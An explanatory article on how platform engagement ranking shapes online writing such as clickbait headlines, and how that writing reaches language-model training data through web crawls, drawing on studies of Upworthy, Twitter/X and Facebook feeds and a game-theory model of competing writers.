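# How engagement-optimized writing enters AI training data, and what it does there

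## From posts and articles to training data

Engagement-optimized writing is text written to draw measurable online reactions, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, which are together called engagement. Social media platforms use predicted engagement to decide what each person sees, so anyone who wants readers has a reason to write for it. The best-known result is clickbait, wording designed to get more clicks or reactions than the content merits. Much of this writing is on public web pages. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect billions of these pages and train their models on them. People then use the models to write more posts and articles, which go back onto the web and into social media feeds.

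### How a feed ranks posts

A platform always has more posts than a person will read. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, describes how platforms usually choose among them. A fast first pass cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the reader is to react to each one, mostly from records of how similar users reacted to similar posts. The platform combines these estimates into one score per post and sorts the posts by score, which is called engagement ranking. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the score on most platforms is mainly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities.

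A toy version with three reactions looks like this:

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) + 10 × P(share)

P(like) is the predicted probability that the reader will like the post, and so on. Take two posts about a town's buses. Post A gives the new timetable and explains which routes have changed. Post B says only a fool still takes the bus and dares readers to disagree.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance, post A | Chance, post B | Points, post A | Points, post B |
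|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 4% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 6% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 1% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Score | | | | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Post B's score is more than twice the other post's, though both are expected to get 12 reactions per hundred readers. The difference comes from the weights, which someone at the platform chose. If every weight were 1, the posts would tie. The score doesn't measure whether a reader found out when the bus leaves.

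Real formulas are longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and describes formulas built around weighted engagement predictions, often with hundreds of other terms. Some of these terms score a post's quality or predict how users would answer a survey about it. Twitter published its engagement formula in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, it was the first major platform to do so. The company, now called X, still releases code. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports one interpretation of the August release, which gives about 20 points when a user copies a post's link to share it, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If the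 toy example's shares are counted as copied links, these weights give post A a score of 0.30 and post B a score of 0.72.

X also subtracts points. Its January 2026 code covered 15 kinds of action, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists blocks, mutes and reports among them. Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a predicted "not interested" subtracted 43.2 points in August and that the figure has since risen to 55.72. At the August figure, a 1 percent chance that the reader would tap "not interested" on post B would cut its score to 0.29, slightly below the timetable's. So whether a feed that ranks by engagement favors provocation depends on its weights, which platforms can change. Facebook once counted a reshare as 30 likes, Narayanan notes, and in 2020 cut that to 1.5.

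### Clicks and considered values

Considered values are what people endorse after reflection, as opposed to what they click on in the moment. In Narayanan's example, a TikTok user swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the speaker does not look like the stereotype of a medical expert, then lingers on an angry video and regrets it later. The platform records how long the user watched, but has no record of the regret unless it asks.

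*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter users, when surveyed, did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement ranking picked for them. A survey answer is probably closer to a person's considered values than a click is, but it is still a quick reply about one post, and most people give it without much reflection. Clicks can also match considered values, since people click on plenty of things they would still defend the next day.

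### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually words or parts of words. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the model's basic task as predicting a probable next token from the tokens before it.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The last bus leaves at midnight." The model receives the words up to "at" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "midnight" 2 percent, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.9. At 50 percent, the penalty would be about 0.7. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make "midnight" slightly more probable in that position. (These weights are unrelated to the weights in a ranking formula.) Then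 it does the same for the next token. A collection of text used for this purpose is called a corpus, and Stoltz and colleagues give its typical size as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens.

This first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers can later give the finished model continual pretraining, which is the same next-token training on new text, such as a year of news or a library of medical papers. It costs far less than starting over, so researchers often use it to study what a certain kind of text does to a model. Post-training comes afterwards and shapes the model into an assistant with example answers, human ratings or rewards for completed tasks.

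A model picks up the manner of its corpus along with the facts because training penalizes prediction errors in the same way on every token, whether the token gives a departure time or expresses contempt. If 30 percent of the headlines in a corpus that begin with "Scientists" continue with "stunned" and 5 percent with "report", a model that has only the first word to go on gets the lowest average penalty by predicting exactly those shares. Models learn attitudes the same way. If most pages about a town's buses are contemptuous, contemptuous words become the likely continuation of a sentence about buses, even if no one at the company intends it.

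This argument has a limit, because a model predicts from context and so learns where lurid headlines occur as well as how they are written. Training on a corpus full of clickbait will make a model good at continuing clickbait, but it won't necessarily make the model produce any when someone asks for help with a tax form. Post-training also pushes the model toward a style its developer chooses. Only experiments can show how much of the corpus's style survives in everyday answers.

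### Common Crawl and what it misses

Many developers start with the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied public web pages since 2008. It publishes a new batch about once a month, each with more than two billion pages. The Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64 percent used filtered versions of the archive.

The Mozilla study *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer as saying that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses in existence. Common Crawl therefore has to choose what to collect, and it chooses mainly by links. It computes each site's harmonic centrality by counting the links on the shortest path from every other site, dividing one by each count, and adding up the results. A site scores high if much of the web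 can reach it in a few steps. Clicks and likes do not enter the calculation, though a page that spreads widely on social media may well collect links along the way.

Link position is a poor guide to what developers keep. They discard most crawled pages using quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which pages enter a corpus. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared more than five million sites and found almost no relation between how fully Common Crawl had covered a site and how many of its pages one such filter accepted.

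Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl explained in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions* (2025) that the organization's crawler never tries to log in and never sends cookies. That shuts out a lot of social media, as Stoltz and colleagues point out. Paywalled sites are likely underrepresented too, according to the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, but some of their articles still get into the archive. Some publishers send the full article and rely on a script in the reader's browser to hide it. The crawler does not run the script, Lindahl wrote, so it does not detect the paywall.

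Other publishers refuse to be crawled. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated visitors may fetch from a site. Search Engine Journal found only three records from bbc.com in the July 2026 crawl of 2.14 billion pages. Some publishers have sent legal letters, Lindahl said in another thread, *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025). Many of the pages that are captured contain little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion page captures across the archive, of which 58 percent yielded at least 500 characters of clean text.

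The login barrier is the one that matters most for engagement-optimized writing. The posts that feeds rank are mostly on platforms the crawler cannot access, so a corpus built from Common Crawl contains fewer of them than one might guess. It does contain a lot of news stories, blogs and shop pages from the open web, many written by people who hoped to see them shared in those feeds. A company that owns a platform, however, can train on the posts directly.

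### What "representative" can mean

People often complain that training data is unrepresentative, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

People who call a training corpus unrepresentative may mean that it does not represent all people equally. Common Crawl clearly does not. English makes up nearly half of a typical monthly crawl, though only about one person in five speaks it, and Stoltz and colleagues cite evidence that younger men write a disproportionate share of the text.

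They may mean that Common Crawl does not represent all existing text, counting each page equally. It does better by that standard, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses it as the best available stand-in for the crawlable web. But even a perfect sample of text would give a firm that publishes ten thousand pages a day ten thousand times the weight of someone who publishes one.

Or they may mean that the corpus does not match what people would endorse on reflection. Someone can stop to read every insulting thread in their feed and still not want a machine to learn conversation from those threads. A corpus chosen by that standard might not resemble either the population or the web, and there would be no single correct version of it because people's considered values differ.

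These aims conflict in practice. Adding pages in Wolof makes a corpus more representative of humanity but less representative of the current web. Deleting clickbait also makes it less representative of the web, and brings it closer to people's considered values only if they reject clickbait when they think about it.

### The loop and its two routes

Put together, the steps form a loop:

1. **Ranking.** A platform orders posts and links by predicted engagement.
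2. **Writing.** People notice what reaches readers and produce more of it, by hand or with AI tools.
3. **Collection.** Crawlers copy public pages into archives such as Common Crawl.
4. **Filtering.** Developers discard most of those pages and keep the rest as a corpus.
5. **Training.** A model learns to predict the corpus, and post-training turns it into an assistant.
6. **New output.** People publish some of what the model writes, platforms rank it, and the loop starts again.

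When a crawler visits a site, it stores one copy of each article, whether nobody opened it or a million people shared it. Popularity alone therefore does little to change a corpus. To have a larger effect, engagement has to change what people write, keep online, copy or link to.

Engagement-optimized writing can enter training data by two routes. The first is people writing for engagement. For example, a newsroom learns that questions in headlines draw clicks, so it uses them. A crawler then collects the pages, and a model is trained on them. No AI is involved until training. This route existed well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a corpus that ends in 2019 would show its effects.

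Training data also includes AI-written text, meaning text that a language model generated or substantially edited, that was selected by engagement. Pew Research Center estimates that 35 percent of the pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release show signs of AI-written text. Suppose a site owner has a model write twenty headlines, tests them on readers and keeps the two that drew the most clicks. Even if the model had no leaning toward drama, the owner's choice introduces one, and the next model trains on the headlines that were kept. Selection can also happen outside the web in a user-curated loop, where people choose among a model's outputs and the developer trains on the ones they kept. Researchers who study such repeated rounds look for homogenization, a fall in the variety of ideas or styles, and for model collapse, a loss of quality or variety in models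 trained over generations on earlier models' output. A common safeguard is to mix in reference data, text from outside the loop, at each round.

The two routes can operate independently, although they overlap whenever someone asks a chatbot for a post that will go viral. The difference matters most to developers cleaning a corpus. If they removed every AI-written page, they would still have two decades of clickbait written by people. AI-written text that survived because it got clicks could also remain after they removed everything that reads like clickbait.

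## What engagement ranking rewards and what users say they want

People who worry about engagement-optimized training data assume that what readers engage with differs from what they value on reflection. If the two matched, a corpus full of popular writing would contain a lot of what people want to read. They do differ, but how much depends on the kind of post and the kind of reaction. The gap is clearest for angry political posts and for replies. Across all tweets, however, users in one large audit slightly preferred the ones the engagement ranking had picked for them.

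### Which headlines get clicks

Upworthy, a website that launched in 2012 and grew very fast by promoting stories on social media, tested its headlines on its own visitors. Editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. The most promising went into an experiment that showed each visitor one version at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) uses the now-public records of 22,743 of these experiments to find out which words drew readers. The data cover about 105,000 story variants, with more than 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks.

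All the headlines in an experiment led to the same story, so the story itself can't explain why one had a higher click rate than another. The researchers excluded experiments that tested only pictures, which left 12,448, and used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

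Those are relative changes. On average, 1.39 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so adding one word like "awful" or "wrong" would raise the rate to about 1.42 percent, or 32 more clicks per 100,000 viewers. Rewriting the whole headline can change the rate much more. In one experiment, two headlines for the same story had click rates of 0.21 and 0.92 percent.

Words associated with sadness increased clicks, moral language and words associated with fear reduced them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. These results don't show a general appetite for outrage. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people share a story, because sharing, unlike reading, shows others where a person stands.

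All of this evidence comes from Upworthy, a site known for clickbait, and its readers may not react like a newspaper's. Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, which makes it more striking that negative words attracted readers there. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* provides some evidence that the pattern extends to articles people post from other news sites.

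Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that a caching problem had probably spoiled the random assignment in tests from June 2013 to January 2014, about 22 percent of the total. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

Upworthy recorded only clicks, which is a more serious limit for a question about considered values. Someone who opens a grim story may be glad to have read it, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt. Robertson did have a personal reason to suspect a gap between what people click and what they value. In PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*, Robertson describes "doomscrolling" during the Covid pandemic and repeatedly going back to the news while knowing that it felt bad.

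### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking chose for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person what each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

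The newest tweets serve as a baseline because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows a lot of angry accounts, both sets will contain angry tweets, so the difference between the two sets shows what the ranking added.

| Effect of engagement ranking, compared with newest first | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
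| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or the author's | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the newest-first results varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so the increase in anger is substantial. The overall gain in what readers wanted is barely above zero.

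The bottom row is the study's closest measure of the gap between what the ranking rewards and what users say they want. Users wanted the political tweets it chose less than the most recent ones from accounts they followed. For tweets as a whole, they very slightly preferred the ranking's choices to chronological order. The engagement-ranked tweets also made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, as well as a little happier. So the ranking selected tweets that provoked stronger emotions, and people disliked that mainly when the subject was politics.

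Milli and colleagues then constructed a hypothetical feed from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want more, and kept the top ten of about twenty. The tweets in this feed were happier in tone, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked feed.

The drawback was that most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far fewer attacks and did not lean further toward the reader's own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and about half of it came from engagement ranking. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from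 the other side if there had been more to choose from.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and few people rate twenty tweets in a row outside a study. People may write their tweets to suit engagement ranking, which would affect the baseline too and make the comparison understate the ranking's total effect.

### Values, likes and replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users about their values rather than about single tweets. In September and October 2024, they gave 715 American X users a questionnaire covering 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, then checked which posts from followed accounts X promoted into each person's "For You" feed.

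For each user, the researchers compared the order of the person's own values with the order of those in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the user's values, so people tend to follow accounts that share their outlook. Posts that X promoted had a weak negative correlation of −0.15, which came mainly from Democrats (−0.23), while the correlation for Republicans was close to zero (−0.04). In a second study by the same team, the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

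Likes and reposts can't easily explain the mismatch, because they followed people's values fairly well. The correlations for likes were 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and those for reposts were higher. The correlations for replies were close to zero, at −0.07 and 0.06. People seem to like posts they agree with and reply to some they don't. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of reactions, but X's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think this could create a loop in which a user argues with a post, the ranking counts the argument as interest, and the user is shown more such posts.

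Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) says the study found that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That goes beyond the paper's figures, in which the two most common public reactions show the opposite pattern. The evidence on replies is also limited, because the researchers had 961 labeled reactions from 149 people, and probably only a few dozen of those reactions were replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

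In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of ragebait, posts that provoke anger. He said that X had since changed the formula to multiply the reply prediction by 15 when a post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If that is right, much of the mismatch between what the ranking rewarded and what users said they wanted came from one adjustable part of the formula.

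*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), by many of the same researchers, had also let users choose the values they wanted to see and reordered their feeds to match. The new order had no correlation with the engagement ranking. This is a milder result than a negative correlation, because it means the engagement ranking was unrelated to the chosen values and would sometimes have matched them by chance.

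### Why time spent can mislead a platform

Even a platform that aimed only to make its users happy could misjudge what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

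Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. The user looks at one item after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
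- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes on to the next one without thinking.

A session begins with a stretch in which the reflective side is getting something out of it. That lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. Eventually the reflective side has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs the user W, because it gives the reflective side nothing and takes time from something else. Adding the two stretches gives the expected number of items, T, and the expected value of the session to the reflective side, S:

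T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose that v is 1.5 and W is 1. The platform can then lengthen sessions in very different ways:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed (T) | Value to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
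| Much harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | about 14 | about 7 |

People spend about the same time on the last two feeds, but one is worth about seven times as much to them. A platform that measures only session length would see the same improvement from both. If it made the third feed even harder to stop using, session length would keep rising until p passed about 0.83, at which point S would turn negative and the user would quit altogether.

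Posts that appeal to the impulsive side are often good ones, and the model allows for this. If v grows with p as v = 1.5 + 0.4p, then S rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Up to p = 0.5, a platform that pursued engagement would also benefit its users.

None of these numbers comes from real users, so although the model shows how a gap could go unnoticed, it doesn't measure the gap on any platform. In the model, the impulsive side keeps people scrolling, but the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a decision to come back is better evidence of value than a long session.

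### How much weight clicks deserve

Engagement ranking does well on that test. Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that it increases retention, the share of users who keep coming back. But users can keep returning to a feed they value only slightly. In the model, they return as long as S is above zero, so they would keep opening the feed worth 1 as well as the one worth 7. Cunningham and colleagues also report that platforms can raise retention further by adding survey answers and measures of quality to the ranking, which suggests that clicks alone don't reflect everything users care about.

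Meta asked people watching short videos on Facebook how well each one matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's earlier rules for identifying a person's interests had a precision of 48.3 percent, meaning that when the rules identified a match, the viewer agreed slightly less than half the time. A large platform's guesses could therefore be far from people's own answers, though being interested in a topic is much less significant than holding a considered value.

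Survey answers can also mislead, because people may say they want serious news when that is the respectable thing to say. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To discourage answers meant to look good, the researchers asked participants to build a feed for an invented person. The participants put accuracy and variety first, but also left room for things the person would enjoy. Only 20 people took part in the final study, and the researchers had excluded anyone who showed no gap between stated preferences and behavior, so the study doesn't show how common the gap is.

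A questionnaire about values can also mislead by being too general. A user who ranks caring above everything else may, for that reason, spend an evening reading about a famine and arguing with people who make light of it. A method that compares the values in posts with the user's questionnaire answers could count some of this activity as a mismatch. Clicks are at least responses to a particular post, and they take some of the user's time.

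People's feeds can also affect what they say they believe. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the "For You" feed or the chronological one, assigned at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among the 4,965 people in the main analysis, those switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged, and their policy priorities became 0.11 standard deviations more conservative. Switching people the other way did not reverse the political change. A survey of long-time users therefore measures opinions that the ranking may already have helped form.

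The same experiment found no significant effect on users' wellbeing, or on how much they disliked the other party. This is only weak evidence against the most pessimistic accounts of engagement ranking because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, changes to ranking are seldom large enough to shift such broad measures. A longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), randomly assigned 9,386 people to either a platform's usual ranking or one of several alternatives meant to improve social relations, and followed them for six months. It reports that the alternatives reduced polarization without reducing engagement. If that holds up, platforms have some room to change what they promote without losing their audience, although not every user would necessarily have asked for less polarization.

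Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones. Somebody who watches an hour of silly videos after work, and would do it again, could fairly call that paternalistic. But ranking by clicks doesn't let users decide what counts either, because platform staff decide how many likes a reply is worth. Following stated values to the letter is also risky, and Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matched a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality."

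The least paternalistic approach is to let people adjust the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that when people do, their choices agree well with surveys and with measures of quality. But few people ever use the controls.

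## How writers adapt to engagement ranking

Engagement ranking gives writers a reason to change what they write, and a simple game-theory model shows why even a careful writer would add clickbait. Writing on real platforms has changed, but most of the evidence can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of other changes that came as publishing moved online. The best exception is a study of newspaper headlines before and after Facebook announced a change to its feed.

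### A game between two writers

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models writers who compete for a place in a feed. Each writer decides how much effort to put into quality, such as checking facts, and how much to use tricks, such as sensational headlines. Both increase engagement, but quality helps readers and tricks harm them.

In the simplest version, with *x* for quality and *y* for tricks, three formulas describe an article:

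Engagement = x + y

Value to the reader = b + x − y/t

Cost to the writer = x + cy

Here *b* is the value of an article written with no effort, *t* is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and *c* is the cost of a unit of tricks. A unit of quality costs 1, and *c* is always less than 1. A value of zero means the reader would be just as happy doing something else, so readers ignore any article with a negative value. Of the articles a reader would accept, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement. The writer of that article earns 1 and the other writer earns nothing, but both pay their costs.

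Suppose two writers are covering the town's new bus timetable, all readers are alike, and b = 0.5, t = 1 and c = 0.1. Some of the articles they could write are:

| Article | Quality | Tricks | Cost | Engagement | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tricks only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | none, since readers ignore it | −0.5 |
| Quality only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
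| Quality and tricks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last two articles cost the same to produce, and the one with tricks wins easily, although it's worth much less to the reader. A writer with a given budget does best by adding tricks until the reader is only just willing to read the article. Any more tricks would drive the reader away unless the writer also added quality, so quality and tricks rise together in the game. If real feeds work like the game, the best-researched articles will tend to have the most sensational headlines.

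Neither writer can settle on a single article, because the other could beat it with slightly more effort. In the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone, both writers vary their effort unpredictably. The effort put into each article is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An article with an effort of 0.6 therefore wins six times in ten, and the writers break even on average.

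### Costlier tricks and random feeds

In this game, quality falls when tricks take more effort. If tricks take no effort, a writer who puts in 0.6 units of effort can produce quality of 0.6 and tricks of 1.1. If each unit of tricks takes 0.5 units of effort, the same total produces quality of only 0.23 and tricks of 0.73. Tricks still take less effort than quality for the same engagement, so the writer keeps using them and has less effort left for quality.

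The equilibrium formulas give these averages for the article that reaches the reader:

| How the platform chooses | Average quality | Average value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks cost 0.1 | 0.56 | almost 0 |
| By engagement, tricks cost 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| At random | 0 | 0.5 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.17 |

When the platform chooses at random, effort doesn't make an article more likely to be shown, so both writers publish the no-effort article and the reader gets 0.5. Engagement ranking produces better articles, but the writers compete by adding tricks until these cancel nearly all of the reader's gain. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all readers are alike, engagement ranking does worse than random choice whenever *b* is positive, which means that a no-effort article is still worth reading, as a bare bus timetable probably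 is. If *b* is zero or negative, the reader gains nothing under either method.

Random choice isn't a good policy, since it gives nobody a reason to do better. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model of a feed that matches viewers with their favorite topics and ignores quality. Creators stop making an effort, and quality collapses. If a platform can measure quality, it can restore the incentive by refusing to show anything below a minimum.

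The results are mixed when readers differ in their tolerance for tricks. In a version of the game based on time spent on a feed, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of reader in which engagement ranking beats random choice, and others in which it loses. They also find cases in which a platform would get more engagement by ranking on quality. A writer who can realistically win only one group of readers has less to gain and invests less.

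Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, because writers would then spend less effort working out how to game them. In the worked example, tricks that take no effort raise average quality to 0.67, but readers don't benefit. The advice applies only while tricks take less effort than quality. A platform that removed most of the reward for tricks would change the game being modeled.

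The game assumes that readers can judge an article's quality and its tricks before they start reading, but clickbait often works because they can't. If a headline can fool people into opening a worthless article, writers can add tricks without adding quality, so tricks and quality need not increase together.

### The Twitter test

To test the link between quality and tricks, Immorlica and colleagues used survey answers that Milli's team had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by the anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of likes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the chronological feed, the correlation was 0.14 for political tweets and close to zero for other tweets.

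These correlations are weak, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. The data would look the same if angry tweets simply attracted more likes, without any extra work from their writers. The results are consistent with the game but give little reason to prefer it to that simpler explanation. The test also can't show that ranking changed how anyone wrote, because it compares tweets at one point in time.

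There is better evidence that ranking increases the reward for sensational writing. Twitter moved from a newest-first feed to algorithmic selection in March 2016. In Jönköping University's *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (2024), Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz compared German newspapers' tweets around the switch with the same papers' Facebook posts. They found that likes rose by 20 percent and retweets by 15 percent within 30 days, and that sensationalist content gained more than quality news. These results show that newspapers had an incentive to be more sensational, but not whether they acted on it.

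### Headlines since 2000

News headlines have moved in the direction such an incentive would push them. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analyzed about 40 million English-language headlines. Roughly nine million came from two decades of the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia. The rest came from a collection of headlines from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010. The study used Upworthy headlines and the titles of scientific papers as benchmarks.

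Headlines grew by about one word every four years. Negative headlines became more common and positive ones less common, while the opposite happened with the titles of scientific papers.

The grammar of headlines changed too. In 2000, about half of the *New York Times*'s headlines were noun phrases, in the style of "New timetable for town buses." That form declined, and full sentences such as "Your bus is about to get slower" became more common at the four main outlets. In the larger collection, full sentences increased until 2018 and then declined. The decline may reflect a change in which sites the collection sampled, because full sentences clearly increased at the outlets it covered consistently. More headlines also contained a verb, a pronoun or a question word. Clickbait writers use pronouns and question words to hint at something the reader has to click to find out, as in "Here's why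 she stopped taking the bus."

The changes appeared at outlets of both higher and lower journalistic quality, and in different sections of the *New York Times*, so neither tabloids nor a shift toward lighter topics can explain them. Negative headlines increased more at right-leaning outlets than elsewhere.

Ranking is only one of the possible causes that Nickl and colleagues discuss:

- **Space.** A web page has room for a headline that would not fit in a printed column. Articles in the *New York Times* became longer as well.
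- **Informal language.** People may now write more as they speak, in headlines as in messages.
- **Imitation.** Writers copy one another, and a style can spread without being more successful.
- **Newsroom habits.** In an earlier study that the researchers cite, journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, though this did not increase clicks.
- **Reader demand.** Editors can test headlines on their own sites and learn what people click on without any help from a social media feed.

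The analysis relates each feature only to the year of publication, and the researchers make no causal claim. *Journalism*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, states that recommendation algorithms reinforce the whole trend, although the study didn't measure any algorithm. The study is strong evidence that professional news writing has come to resemble clickbait, but it only weakly supports engagement ranking as the reason.

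The researchers do give one example that points to ranking. Upworthy's long, teasing headlines spread widely on Facebook in 2013, when the feed favored posts that got many clicks. Facebook then began to favor other reactions, and Upworthy's business faltered. One company's history can't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to look at what other publishers did when a platform changed its ranking formula.

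### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions." *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the company's internal documents about the change. In the point system Facebook used to measure success, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to bring friends and family closer together. The documents show that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and other interactions.

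That fall, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading best. One BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with one another about race. The company's self-care articles and animal stories had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

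Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to try to avoid such attacks, but said "you use what works." Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online.

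These accounts are valuable because they come from people who wrote the posts and give ranking as their reason, but that explanation also suits them. Hagey and Horwitz note that BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018, so the company had an interest in getting the change reversed. A political party might prefer to blame Facebook for its own attacks on opponents. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and no published count of posts supports it.

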